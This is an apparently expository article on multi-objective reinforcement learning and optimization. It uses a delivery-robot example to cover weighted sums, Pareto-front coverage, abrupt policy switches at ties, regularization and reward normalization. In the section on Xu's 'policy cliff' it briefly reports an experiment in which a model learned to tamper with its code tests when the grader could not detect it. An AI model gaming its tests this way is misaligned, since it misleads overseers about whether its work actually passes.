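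On a nonconvex front, with 15 solutions, the variance was 632 × 10⁻⁴ for evenly spaced weights and 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ for adaptive weighted sum. Normal-boundary intersection ranged from 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 11 × 10⁻⁴ depending on where its searches started, and each time it returned one solution that was not on the Pareto front. The extra running time was much larger here, since evenly spaced weights took 0.4 seconds and the other methods took between 18 seconds and nearly five minutes.

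De Weck, one of the two professors named on the slides, co-developed adaptive weighted sum, so the choice of examples may favour it. But the slides report that the rival method spaced points more evenly on the first example. The disadvantage of evenly spaced weights is also too large to depend on the choice of examples.

In structural engineering, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) compared methods for trading off a beam's volume against its compliance (how much it gives under load), using 20 points per method. The weighted sum produced an irregular front, partly because the search got stuck in local solutions. Minimizing one objective while capping the other spaced the points more regularly but crowded them at low or high volumes, depending on which objective was capped.

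The paper also measured hypervolume, the area between the points found and a poor reference point. It is larger when the points are better and cover the front more fully. The weighted sum scored 0.4629 and the best method 0.4681, a difference of about 1%, so hypervolume can be close to the best even when the points are poorly spaced. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019) accepts that evenly spaced weights don't generally give well-distributed outcomes, but still considers weighted sums well suited to a rough approximation of the front.

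The main convenience of a weighted sum in reinforcement learning is that standard training methods apply. The designer loses this with a constraint on outcomes, such as "at least 31 parcels per shift on average", which is a reason to keep the weighted sum and change only the weights.

### Choosing the next weight from earlier results

If the set of policies is finite, the designer can find every policy that any weight selects by training at the weights where policies tie. She trains at weights 0 and 1, then at the weight where the two resulting policies would score equally. If some other policy is best anywhere between 0 and 1, training at the tie will find a new policy, because the difference between two policies' scores is linear in the weight. A policy that is no better than the first policy at weight 0 but overtakes it before the tie must still be ahead of it at the tie.

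With energy in watt-hours, weights 0 and 1 give A and E, which tie at a weight of 0.9956. Training there finds C. Training at 0.9901, where A and C tie, finds B, and training at 0.9990, where C and E tie, finds D. Four more runs, at the ties between neighbouring policies, confirm that there are no others to find. The search takes nine runs, compared with 1,001 for the evenly spaced sweep, and would also take nine in kilowatt-hours because the ties move with the units. Optimistic linear support, which Jiang and colleagues use as a baseline, works on this principle. It depends on training finding the best policy at each tie, since a failed run can make the designer stop searching too early.

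A smooth front has infinitely many points, so the aim is usually to cover it evenly. *SURF* does this in rounds. It starts with evenly spaced weights and trains one policy for each. It then adds up the distances between neighbouring return vectors, starting from one end of the front, to estimate what fraction of the front's length lies below each weight. For the next round, it uses these estimates to pick weights that should divide the front into equal lengths.

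This works well on the quarter circle. The five evenly spaced weights give points whose distances from their neighbours are 0.32, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.32, so the point for weight 0.25 is 21% of the way along the front instead of 25%. Interpolating between the known fractions with straight lines gives new weights of 0, 0.288, 0.5, 0.712 and 1. The weights that space the points exactly evenly are 0, 0.293, 0.5, 0.707 and 1, so one correction removes most of the error. The actual method interpolates with a smooth curve. It can also move the weights only part of the way in each round to limit the effect of errors, and it continues training each policy from where it left off.

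Jiang and colleagues compared this with evenly spaced weights under the same training budget. They tested both on three standard control tasks and on a small language model that summarized Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual faithfulness.

| Task | Largest gap divided by smallest, even weights | The same, adjusted weights | Hypervolume relative to even weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
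| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.2 | 1.5 | 2.11 |
| Fishwood | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| MountainCar | 75.0 | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| Reddit summaries | 5.9 | 2.9 | 1.07 |

In Fishwood, where the agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, evenly spaced weights already did well, so there was little to gain. The gap ratios for MountainCar and the summaries are noisy, and for the adjusted weights the standard deviations are at least as large as the averages. On Deep Sea Treasure, optimistic linear support had a gap ratio of 26.9, which is worse than that of evenly spaced weights, but it had about twice their hypervolume. Finding every policy that some weight selects is a different goal from spacing policies evenly, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

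The convergence theory for *SURF* assumes that the best policy changes smoothly with the weight. In the reinforcement learning version, this comes from a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from a reference policy. If the agent makes only a single choice among several actions, the traversal speed is

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}\;\,\text{Var}(R_1 - R_2)$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rewards of an action and the variance is over the actions the policy takes. The point on the front therefore moves fastest at weights where the policy divides its choices among actions with very different trade-offs. With a weak penalty this happens only close to the threshold weights, and the policy changes almost suddenly.

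Even spacing still depends on the units of each objective, because those units affect the distance between two return vectors. On the quarter circle, five evenly spaced points are 22.5 degrees apart. If the designer stretches the first axis tenfold and spaces the points evenly along the new curve, the three middle points correspond to roughly 75, 60 and 40 degrees on the original circle, instead of 67.5, 45 and 22.5. A user of *SURF* must therefore decide how many units of one objective count as the same distance as one unit of the other, and that decision affects which policies she sees.

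With more than two objectives, the front that the designer has to cover is a surface. *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) extends the method to this case by estimating how much of the front's area each region of weights covers. The designer can also ask for more points in a part of the front that interests her. On an artificial three-objective front with strong distortion, 63 evenly spaced weights left one region with almost ten times its fair share of the area. With adjusted weights, every region had less than twice its share.

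Covering the front gets harder with each added objective. In theory, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/(M-1)}$ for $N$ weight vectors and $M$ objectives. Doubling the number of weight vectors reduces the error to a quarter of its previous value with two objectives, to half with three, and to about 76% with six.

Most of these experiments use Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, rather than a weighted sum, so uneven coverage is not peculiar to sums. But evenly spaced weights can cover a flat front evenly under the Tchebycheff rule, whereas a flat front is the worst case for a weighted sum, because all its points tie at a single weight. *What Weights Work for You?* (Li and Yao, 2017) reports that in evolutionary optimization, uniform weights often work well on fronts shaped like the set of weights but may fail on others.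 Li and Yao call it an open problem to choose suitable weights without knowing the front beforehand, and their method adjusts the weights during the search.

It is less clear that adjusting weights during training produces better policies. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) used hypervolume to guide the weights while training language models. With each of three training algorithms, at least one weight setting beat the baselines on every objective. That is a lenient test, because only one of several settings had to succeed. In the runs analysed more closely, the balanced setting did worse than the other two.

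*LEMUR* (2026), which trains a population of policies from preference feedback, also starts with evenly spaced weights and adjusts them during training. On a simulated running robot, adjusting the weights gave returns comparable to keeping them fixed or drawing random ones at every update. The method keeps the adjustment because it reportedly improves stability and coverage in other environments. This test compared returns, so it doesn't show whether adjusting the weights spread the policies more evenly along the front.

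## Why a small change in weights can switch the policy

Suppose the delivery robot's designer measures energy in kilowatt-hours and puts a weight of 0.33 on parcels and 0.67 on energy. Policy C scores slightly higher than D, so training selects C. If she raises the weight on parcels to 0.34, D scores slightly higher, so training selects D and the robot's energy use rises by half, from 4 kWh per shift to 6.

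| Weight on parcels | Score of C | Score of D | Best policy | Parcels | Energy (kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.32 | 10.08 | 10.00 | C | 40 | 4 |
| 0.33 | 10.52 | 10.50 | C | 40 | 4 |
| 0.34 | 10.96 | 11.00 | D | 44 | 6 |
| 0.35 | 11.40 | 11.50 | D | 44 | 6 |

The best score rises by 0.44, 0.48 and 0.50 from row to row, so someone monitoring only the weighted sum would notice nothing unusual. If $w$ is the weight on parcels, C scores $44w - 4$ and D scores $50w - 6$. The best score follows the higher of these two lines, so its slope changes where they cross, at $w = 1/3$, but the score doesn't jump. The return vector jumps there from (40, −4) to (44, −6), because the robot has no policy in between. It then stays the same until $w$ reaches 0.75.

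Kusari and How (2019), in *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, estimated the best achievable value at weights for which they had not trained an agent. They argue that this value changes smoothly with the weights, and that one can therefore interpolate smoothly between policies too. For the robot, interpolating between the best scores at 0.32 and 0.35 gives 10.55 at 0.33, close to the true 10.52, but the claim about policies fails because there is no policy a third of the way from C to D.

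The switch does little harm if the weights are the designer's true exchange rate. At a weight of 0.33, choosing D instead of C would lower the weighted sum by only 0.02 points. The switch matters more if the weight was a rough guess, or if energy use has consequences that the sum leaves out, such as a charger that can't supply 6 kWh overnight.

### What sets the size of a jump

A threshold weight depends on the ratio of parcels gained to energy used, not on the size of either. A switch that adds 4 parcels for 2 kWh has the same threshold as one that adds 400 parcels for 200 kWh. The size of the jump is the distance between neighbouring policies that some weight can select, so it depends on the shape of the front.

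Jumps are long where the front has a long straight stretch or a dent, because the points between the two ends never win outright.

A front that is almost straight behaves much the same way. Take the curve

$$f_2 = 1 - f_1 + 0.02\,f_1(1 - f_1)$$

with $f_1$ between 0 and 1. At its middle, it bulges above the straight line by only 0.005. Every point on it is the best choice at some weight, but those weights all lie between 0.495 and 0.505. If the middle were 0.005 below the line instead, the best point would jump from one end to the other at 0.5. A designer who tunes the weight in steps of 0.01 could hardly tell these cases apart.

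Deep Sea Treasure, the treasure-hunting task from the previous section, has a much deeper dent in its original version. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original treasures as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The treasure worth 1 is one step from the start, and the treasure worth 124 is in the opposite corner, 19 steps away. With a weight of $w$ on treasure and $1-w$ on time, these two tie when

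$$w - (1-w) = 124w - 19(1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{18}{141} \approx 0.128$$

At a weight between 0.12 and 0.13, the treasures worth 1 and 124 points both score −0.74. None of the other eight scores above −2.36 at that weight, and none of them wins at any other weight. Raising the weight from 0.12 to 0.13 therefore makes the agent skip those eight and go from a return of 1 point in 1 step to 124 points in 19 steps. The treasure worth 74, for example, is 17 steps away and would have to be worth more than 110 for any weight to select it.

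Trained agents show the same gap. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), agents trained on weighted sums found only the extreme solutions of a Deep Sea Treasure task with a non-convex Pareto front. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks several return vectors at once, missed only one point on the front. All the methods ended with similar hypervolumes, so comparing hypervolumes would not have revealed the gap.

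Researchers also use a version whose treasures range from 0.7 to 23.7 and whose front has no dents. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that weighted sums can in principle find all ten treasures. The one worth 20.3 is a borderline case. The treasures worth 19.6, 20.3 and 22.4 are 13, 14 and 17 steps away, so each extra step adds exactly 0.7. The middle one ties with both neighbours at a weight of 0.588, and at any other weight one of them scores higher. If Abdolmaleki and colleagues used these values, the tie explains one of the two points their 101 runs missed.

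The original Deep Sea Treasure task is a poor guide to how large jumps usually are. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes it as quite basic and not always representative of practical problems. The agent can occupy only 60 squares, and its moves are deterministic.

### Ties and repeated runs

At a weight of exactly 1/3, C and D both score 10.67, and so does any mixture of them, such as C on Mondays and D on other days. The weighted sum ranks them all equally, so which one is chosen depends on details such as the random starting point of training or the order in which the program compares actions.

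Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble because training only estimates the scores. Suppose the estimated difference between C and D has a standard error of 0.1, about 1% of the score, and the errors are normally distributed. At a weight of 0.34, D's true score is 0.04 higher than C's. About 66% of training runs would then select D and 34% would select C, so two runs with identical settings would select different policies 45% of the time. At a weight of 0.4, D's lead is 0.4 and practically every run would select it.

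Between weights of about 0.306 and 0.361, at least one run in twenty would select the lower-scoring policy. Four times as much data would halve both the standard error and the width of this range.

Averaging over runs can hide the disagreement between them. At 0.34, the average over many runs would be 42.6 parcels and 5.3 kWh, which looks like a compromise between C and D although no run produced it. A plot of average returns against weights would show a gradual slope where each run has a sudden switch. Plotting each run separately would avoid this.

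### Gradient descent on summed losses

With only five policies, training can compare them all. A neural network usually learns by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces a quantity called the loss. The result can depend on the starting point.

*Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) compares two models trained with the same optimization method on the same two losses, combined as $L_1 + \alpha L_2$. The models have differently shaped Pareto fronts. With one model, changing $\alpha$ moved the solution gradually along the front. The other model's front had a dent, and its solutions formed two clusters, each of which ignored one of the losses. Changing $\alpha$ affected how many starting points led to each cluster but never produced a balanced solution.

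A quarter circle shows how this works. Suppose the model has one adjustable number, an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, and its losses are $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$. Because the aim is now to make both small, the curve between the two ends is a dent. The slope of the total loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(\sin\theta + \alpha\cos\theta\right) = \cos\theta - \alpha\sin\theta$$

This is positive when $\tan\theta$ is less than $1/\alpha$, so gradient descent reduces the angle to 0. From a larger angle, gradient descent increases it to 90 degrees. The dividing angle is 45 degrees when $\alpha$ is 1 and 39.8 degrees when $\alpha$ is 1.2. A run that starts at 42 degrees therefore ends with losses of 0 and 1 when $\alpha$ is 1, but 1 and 0 when $\alpha$ is 1.2.

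Each starting point has its own threshold. The run from 42 degrees switches when $\alpha$ reaches about 1.11, and a run from 30 degrees at about 1.73. When $\alpha$ is 1.2, the run from 30 degrees ends with a total loss of 1.2, although the loss at the other end is 1. Near a threshold, two runs with different starting points can therefore end at different policies even if neither has any estimation error.

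Degrave and Korshunova note that people rarely plot the two losses separately. Someone who looks only at the total may conclude that $\alpha$ needs more tuning, when no value of $\alpha$ would give the balance they want. A follow-up post recommends a method of multipliers from 1988, which holds one loss at a chosen level while reducing the other. Degrave and Korshunova's demonstration is a toy example, so it can't show how often real models have this problem. They also say that nobody can check the shape of the front in practical applications.

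An agent that can randomize between policies can fill in a dent on average, but the best policy still jumps at the threshold. The dent becomes a straight stretch, and at every other weight the weighted sum along that stretch is highest at one of its ends.

### Smoothing the switch

A common way to make the change gradual is entropy regularization, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Entropy measures that randomness. If the agent maximizes its expected score plus $t$ times the entropy, it chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/t}$. The constant $t$ is called the temperature. If the robot chooses between C and D at the start of each shift, the probability of D is

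$$P(D) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6w-2)/t}}$$

At a temperature of 0.1, moving the weight from 0.33 to 0.34 raises this probability from 0.45 to 0.60. At 0.01, the same move raises it from 0.12 to 0.98, nearly as abrupt a change as without regularization. At temperature $t$, the probability goes from 10% to 90% over a range of weights about $0.73t$ wide, so the designer can make the switch as gradual as she likes by raising the temperature.

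The drawback is that the agent sometimes chooses options that score worse. With $n$ options at temperature $t$, the expected score falls short of the best by at most $t \ln n$, which is 0.16 for five policies at a temperature of 0.1. The actual shortfall at a weight of 0.34 is about 0.016, because C is almost as good as D. At a temperature of 1, the robot would follow B or E on about 14% of shifts, and the expected shortfall would be 0.27 out of 11.

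Smoothing also doesn't produce a compromise policy, because the robot still uses either 4 or 6 kWh on any one shift. If its battery holds only 5 kWh, the robot runs out of power every time it follows D.

Regularization also makes the size of the weights matter, not just their ratio. Doubling both weights doubles every score, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. In the earlier switch to watt-hours, the designer's corrected weights kept the same exchange rate but nearly doubled every score, because the parcel weight rose from 0.5 to about 0.999. If she left the temperature unchanged, the robot would act less randomly.

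Language-model developers more often use KL regularization, which penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the resulting formula for a weighted sum, which multiplies the exponential term by the reference policy's probability. Suppose the robot's reference policy chooses C on 90% of shifts and D on 10%. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot is equally likely to choose C or D at a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.333. If the designer values a kilowatt-hour at 1.8 parcels, D has the higher score, but the robot still chooses C on 68% of shifts. An exchange rate calculated from the weights alone would therefore be misleading.

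The penalty's effect also depends on whether the reference policy stays fixed. Jiang and colleagues explain that with a fixed reference, each weight has a single best policy, and a small change in the weight can change that policy only by a proportionate amount. The formula in the 2021 paper uses the policy from the previous round of training as its reference, so the preference for the higher-scoring option can build up over successive rounds. With a weight of 0.34 and a temperature of 0.1, a robot starting from even odds would choose D with probability 0.60 after one round and 0.98 after ten. The penalty then slows the switch, but the final policy still changes abruptly as the weight changes.

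### The policy cliff in language models

Xu (2025) argues in *The Policy Cliff* that ties help explain why language models trained by reinforcement learning can change their behaviour abruptly. Xu treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. The theorems assume a discount factor below 1 and continuity conditions that hold automatically when the vocabulary is finite and the text has a maximum length.

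If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the best achievable values change by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The best policy also changes continuously if every state has a single best action and still does under all nearby rewards. But if several actions tie in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can change the policy abruptly. To prove this, Xu raises the value of one tied action by $\varepsilon$ and works backwards to find rewards that would produce the new values. These rewards differ from the original ones by at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$, but they make the chosen action the only best one. Choosing evenly among $m$ tied actions doesn't prevent the abrupt change, because a fraction $(m-1)/m$ of the probability still has to move to the chosen action.

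Ties should be common when a reward checks only whether the final answer is correct, since many different texts earn the same reward. But the theorem doesn't imply that the resulting jump matters, because the tied actions might be two synonyms.

The theorem also concerns changes in rewards, and Xu keeps the weights fixed even when extending it to several reward models. Changing a weight changes the combined reward, but only by a multiple of the reward it applies to. Two answers that are equally correct, safe and well formatted tie however those three rewards are weighted. So changing a weight can cause a switch only between policies with different return vectors, such as C and D.

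A new reward term can break ties left by the existing terms. Xu's example is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the reasoning misses a target length. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker, but despite its small weight it can also compete with correctness, because missing the target by 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.3 points.

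Xu proves that entropy regularization removes the discontinuity. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the fraction of probability that moves in any state is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2t(1-\gamma)}$$

This guarantee can be weak. At a temperature of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the designer could change the rewards by at most 0.00002 and still be sure that no more than 10% of the probability would move. The amount that actually moves may be much smaller than the bound.

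Most of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments, some of which changed the reward substantially. In one, a model learned to tamper with the tests for its code when the grader couldn't detect the tampering, but not when the grader penalized it. This shows that rewards affect behaviour, but the experiment didn't test small changes in reward.

Xu also trained three versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Two runs differed only in what Xu calls a slight modification to the safety reward model, but their results differed markedly across safety and human-values benchmarks. The third used the same reward models as the first but left out about 200 ambiguous prompts, and its results also differed substantially from the first run's.

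Xu doesn't quantify the modification or report repeated runs with identical settings. Xu also says that noise in training can make runs differ, especially when actions tie, so the differences might have appeared without any change to the rewards. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic, quantitative tests. One such test would be to train several times at each of many closely spaced weights. If there is a threshold, runs at the same weight should agree when that weight is far from the threshold and split into two groups when it is close.

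## Normalization schemes and the trade-off each one assumes

Designers often don't know how many parcels a kilowatt-hour is worth, so many of them normalize instead, rescaling every objective to a similar size and giving each the same weight. Rescaling also helps with training, because neural networks learn best from numbers of moderate size. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that with ordinary gradient descent, doubling the values a network has to predict makes the updates to its lower layers four times as large. Predicting energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours would therefore make those updates a million times as large.

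Rescaling can solve the technical problem, but the designer still needs an exchange rate between the rewards. If she normalizes them and then uses equal weights, the normalization scheme determines that rate.

### The exchange rate behind equal weights

Most schemes subtract a number $a_k$ from the return on objective $k$ and divide by a positive number $s_k$. If the designer then applies weights $v_k$, a policy's score is

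$$\sum_k v_k\,\frac{V_k^{\pi} - a_k}{s_k} = \sum_k \frac{v_k}{s_k}\,V_k^{\pi} - \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking. What matters is $v_k/s_k$, the effective weight on the original reward. For the delivery robot, the exchange rate in parcels per kilowatt-hour is

$$\lambda = \frac{v_e/s_e}{v_p/s_p} = \frac{v_e}{v_p}\cdot\frac{s_p}{s_e}$$

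With equal weights, the trade-off is $s_p/s_e$. If a scheme divides parcels by 35 and energy by 8, equal weights make 35 parcels worth 8 kWh.

The subtraction is harmless only because the designer adds the objectives. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining language models trained for different preferences, considers a rule that maximizes the worst-scoring objective instead. If one reward is lower than all the others for every answer, that rule depends largely on that reward, so the choice of zero point matters a great deal.

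The table gives the exchange rates that five schemes imply for the robot at equal weights. Policy B is best at exchange rates between 5 and 20 parcels per kWh, and C is best between 2 and 5. The last two columns repeat the calculation without policy E.

| Divide each objective by | Implied rate | Best policy | Rate without E | Best without E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reference values (40 parcels, 10 kWh) | 4 | C | 4 | C |
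| Its range | 35/8 = 4.4 | C | 34/5 = 6.8 | B |
| Its standard deviation | 13.0/2.87 = 4.5 | C | 13.2/1.92 = 6.8 | B |
| Its largest value | 45/9 = 5 | B and C tie | 44/6 = 7.3 | B |
| Its sum over all policies | 169/22 = 7.7 | B | 124/13 = 9.5 | B |

### Reference values and largest values

The simplest scheme divides each objective by a fixed amount:

$$\tilde{V}_k = \frac{V_k}{V_k^{\text{ref}}}$$

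In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) divide each of a hybrid truck's six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and exhaust emissions, by a fixed reference amount. Because the divisors never change, the exchange rates between the costs don't either. But equal weights are right only if the reference amounts are worth the same.

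The designer can divide each reward by an existing system's performance, so that a 1% gain in parcels counts as much as a 1% saving in energy. If the robot currently follows policy C, she divides by 40 parcels and 4 kWh. This makes 1 kWh worth 10 parcels, and B wins. B also wins if she takes her reference values from A, B or D, and it ties with C if she takes them from E. This method sets the exchange rate to the reference policy's average parcels per kWh. Policy C delivers 10 parcels per kWh on average, but moving from B to C adds only 5 per extra kWh.

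A designer with no reference values may divide by the largest value any policy reaches, ignoring its sign:

$$\tilde{V}_k = \frac{V_k}{\max_{\pi}|V_k^{\pi}|}$$

The result depends on where zero is. Suppose the robot's meter also counts 1 kWh per shift for lighting the depot, whichever policy the robot follows. The largest energy figure rises from 9 to 10, the implied rate falls from 5 to 4.5, and C now beats B instead of tying with it.

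An objective that barely varies, such as the earlier percentage of undamaged parcels, keeps little influence under this scheme.

### Range normalization

Range normalization sets the worst value on the front to 0 and the best to 1:

$$\tilde{V}_k = \frac{V_k - V_k^{\text{worst}}}{V_k^{\text{best}} - V_k^{\text{worst}}}$$

Engineers call the list of best values the utopia or ideal point and the list of worst values the nadir point. The adaptive weighted sum method in Alfaris's lecture starts by normalizing the objectives with these two points. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) describes the normalized front as fitting inside a box that runs from 0 to 1 on each axis.

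Equal weights now mean that going from worst to best is worth the same on every objective. With two objectives, the two ends of the front tie, because each is best on one objective and worst on the other. The policy farthest outside the straight line between them scores highest. For the robot, that line runs from A to E, and C is farthest outside it.

The scheme gives a trivial objective as much influence as an important one. If the designer adds the undamaged percentage with the same weight, its range of 0.2 percentage points counts as much as 35 parcels. At 40 parcels per shift, 0.2 percentage points is one damaged parcel every 12 or 13 shifts.

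### Removing a policy that nobody chose

With all five policies and weights of 0.5, range normalization gives C a score of 0.74 and B a score of 0.72. E scores 0.5, so it is not a serious candidate. If the designer removes E, the range of parcels falls only from 35 to 34, but the range of energy falls from 8 to 5 kWh. Each kilowatt-hour then takes up more of the scale, so the implied rate rises from 4.4 to 6.8 parcels per kilowatt-hour. B now scores higher than C, 0.69 to 0.64.

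The robot's abilities under B and C are the same as before, and so are the stated weights. Removing E changes the choice only because E set the upper end of both scales.

*Utility Theory Violations by Multi-Criteria Hierarchical Weighting Methods* (Lund, 1994) criticized weighting methods for this kind of reversal. Under utility theory's principle of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding new options can't turn a losing option into the winner. Adding E back to the robot's list violates this principle because it makes C the winner.

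Lund's own counterexample divides each score by the criterion's total over all options, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Option 1 scores 1 and 5 on the two criteria, and option 2 scores 2 and 4. A third option, which option 2 dominates, scores 2 and 2. Option 1 beats option 2 by 0.39 to 0.37. Lund then changes the third option's scores to 0 and 4. Option 2 still dominates it, but now beats option 1 by 0.40 to 0.37.

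The switch happens because the implied exchange rate between the criteria changes. Option 1 has one more unit of the second criterion and one fewer of the first, so it wins if a unit of the second is worth more than a unit of the first. In the first case, the effective weights are 0.25/5 and 0.75/11, so a unit of the second criterion is worth 1.36 units of the first. In the second case, the effective weights are 0.25/3 and 0.75/13, so a unit of the second criterion is worth only 0.69 units of the first.

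To test how often such methods pick the wrong option, Lund generated random decision problems in which each unit of a criterion had a known value. He used those values directly as importance weights and compared the method's choice with the option of highest total value. The two differed in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the number of options and criteria. But Lund drew every performance figure from the same range, so the sums for different criteria differed only by chance. The same mistake should cause more disagreement when the criteria are as different as parcels and watt-hours.

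A designer can avoid the reversal by changing the weights whenever the scale changes. If she values a kilowatt-hour at 3 parcels, she needs weights of about 0.59 on parcels and 0.41 on energy while E is on the list, and 0.69 and 0.31 after removing it. But if she knows the exchange rate well enough to do this, she could have used it without normalizing.

### Fixed ranges and local ranges

Another solution is to choose the ends of each scale in advance. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) distinguishes local scales, which run from the worst to the best available option, from global scales, whose ends come from the decision maker's experience or aims.

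Monat gives the example of a car buyer who assigns a weight of 0.7 to price and 0.1 each to fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on her list cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a local scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car gets 10 points for price and the most expensive gets 0. The cheapest car wins, even though the $16,000 car equals or beats it on everything else. Monat then supposes that the buyer considers $12,000 excellent and $20,000 terrible. If those prices set the ends of the scale, the three cars score 5.125, 5 and 4.875 for price, and the most expensive car wins easily because it is the best in every other respect.

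A robot designer could likewise fix the ranges at 0 to 40 parcels and 0 to 10 kWh, regardless of which policies are available. D and E would score above 1 for parcels, which does no harm. The implied rate stays at 4 parcels per kWh with or without E, so removing E can't cause a reversal. Fixing the ranges doesn't make the rate correct, though. A colleague who considers 0 to 5 kWh the natural range would get a rate of 8 parcels per kWh and select B.

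Some recent methods normalize by a more local range. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalizes the rewards in each recorded episode by the range among episodes with similar preference weights. The same normalized reward can then stand for different amounts of the original reward in different parts of the front. If the robot's designer normalized a weighted sum this way, the range over A and B would imply a rate of 20 parcels per kWh, and the range over D and E a third of a parcel per kWh.

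### Why the worst value is hard to find

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that normalizing language-model rewards by their range requires knowing that range in advance. The best values are easier to find than the worst, since the designer can train one policy for each objective alone.

With two objectives, those same runs also give the worst values, because the policy on the front that is best on energy is worst on parcels. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves this for any problem with two objectives, provided the two end policies exist and are on the front.

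This condition matters in practice because an agent trained only to save energy has no reason to deliver more parcels than it must. Suppose it finds a policy that uses 1 kWh, like A, but delivers only 4 parcels instead of 10. A dominates this policy, so the policy isn't on the front. If the designer still takes 4 as the worst value, the range of parcels becomes 41, the implied rate becomes 41/8, or about 5.1, and B wins instead of C.

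With three objectives, the worst value may not appear in any of the single-objective runs, even if they all succeed. Suppose those runs give return vectors of (10, 5, 5), (5, 10, 5) and (5, 5, 10), so the worst value on each objective appears to be 5. But a fourth policy with returns of (8, 8, 1) may exist. None of the other three dominates it, because each is worse on the first objective or the second. The true range of the third objective is therefore 9 instead of 5, and a designer who misses the fourth policy gives this objective 1.8 times the effective weight she intended.

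*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* notes that with more than two objectives, optimizing each objective once isn't enough to find the worst values. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) adds that the search has to explore regions that are good for a few objectives and poor for the rest. These regions usually don't interest someone who wants one balanced solution. The designer therefore has to spend computing time on policies she will reject in order to set the scale.

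### Standard deviations and drifting weights

A designer can also subtract the mean $\mu_k$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$\tilde{V}_k = \frac{V_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

With equal weights, one standard deviation of parcels is then worth one standard deviation of energy. The standard deviation is less sensitive to a single extreme policy than the range is, but removing E still changes the winner, as the table shows.

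During training, there is usually no list of policies to compare, so the program calculates the standard deviation from the episodes it has seen, which includes random variation. Suppose the standard deviation from shift to shift is 4 parcels for deliveries and 1 kWh for energy use. The implied rate is 4 parcels per kWh, which favours C. If a faulty meter adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2 kWh, the measured standard deviation of energy use rises to about 2.2 kWh. The rate then falls to 1.8, which favours D, so the less accurate meter makes the robot use more energy.

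Programs commonly update the mean and standard deviation as training goes on. For each new value $Y$, van Hasselt and colleagues calculate

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \nu - \mu^2$$

where $\nu$ is a running average of the squared values. The step size $\beta$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old data lose influence.

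Gymnasium, a widely used reinforcement learning library, offers a version of this that divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. According to its documentation page, *Reward Wrappers*, the scaling depends on past episodes and will be wrong if the policy has changed recently. MO-Gymnasium, the related library for several objectives, has a function that normalizes one chosen objective and leaves the others unchanged (*Wrappers*), so a designer who normalizes only energy still has to consider the unit of the parcel reward.

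Changing the divisor mostly affects how fast the agent learns when there is a single reward, but with several rewards it changes how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. The effective weight on objective $k$ at time $t$ is $v_k/\sigma_k(t)$, where the divisor $\sigma_k(t)$ depends on what the agent has been doing.

The agent may then have no stable policy to settle on. Suppose that results under policy B vary from shift to shift with standard deviations of 3 parcels and 1 kWh. The implied rate is 3 parcels per kWh, at which C is the best policy. If the standard deviations under C are 6 parcels and 1 kWh, the rate rises to 6, at which B is best. Once the agent has followed either policy for long enough, the other will score higher. If the running averages change slowly, the rate will stay near 5, where B and C tie, whatever the designer thinks a kilowatt-hour is worth.

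A running range also drifts. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems with several objectives, uses the highest reward so far as each objective's best value. If the robot's record rises from 30 parcels to 45, the effective weight on parcels falls by a third. The paper acknowledges that this may make training unstable, but reports that the agent eventually learns the best behaviour.

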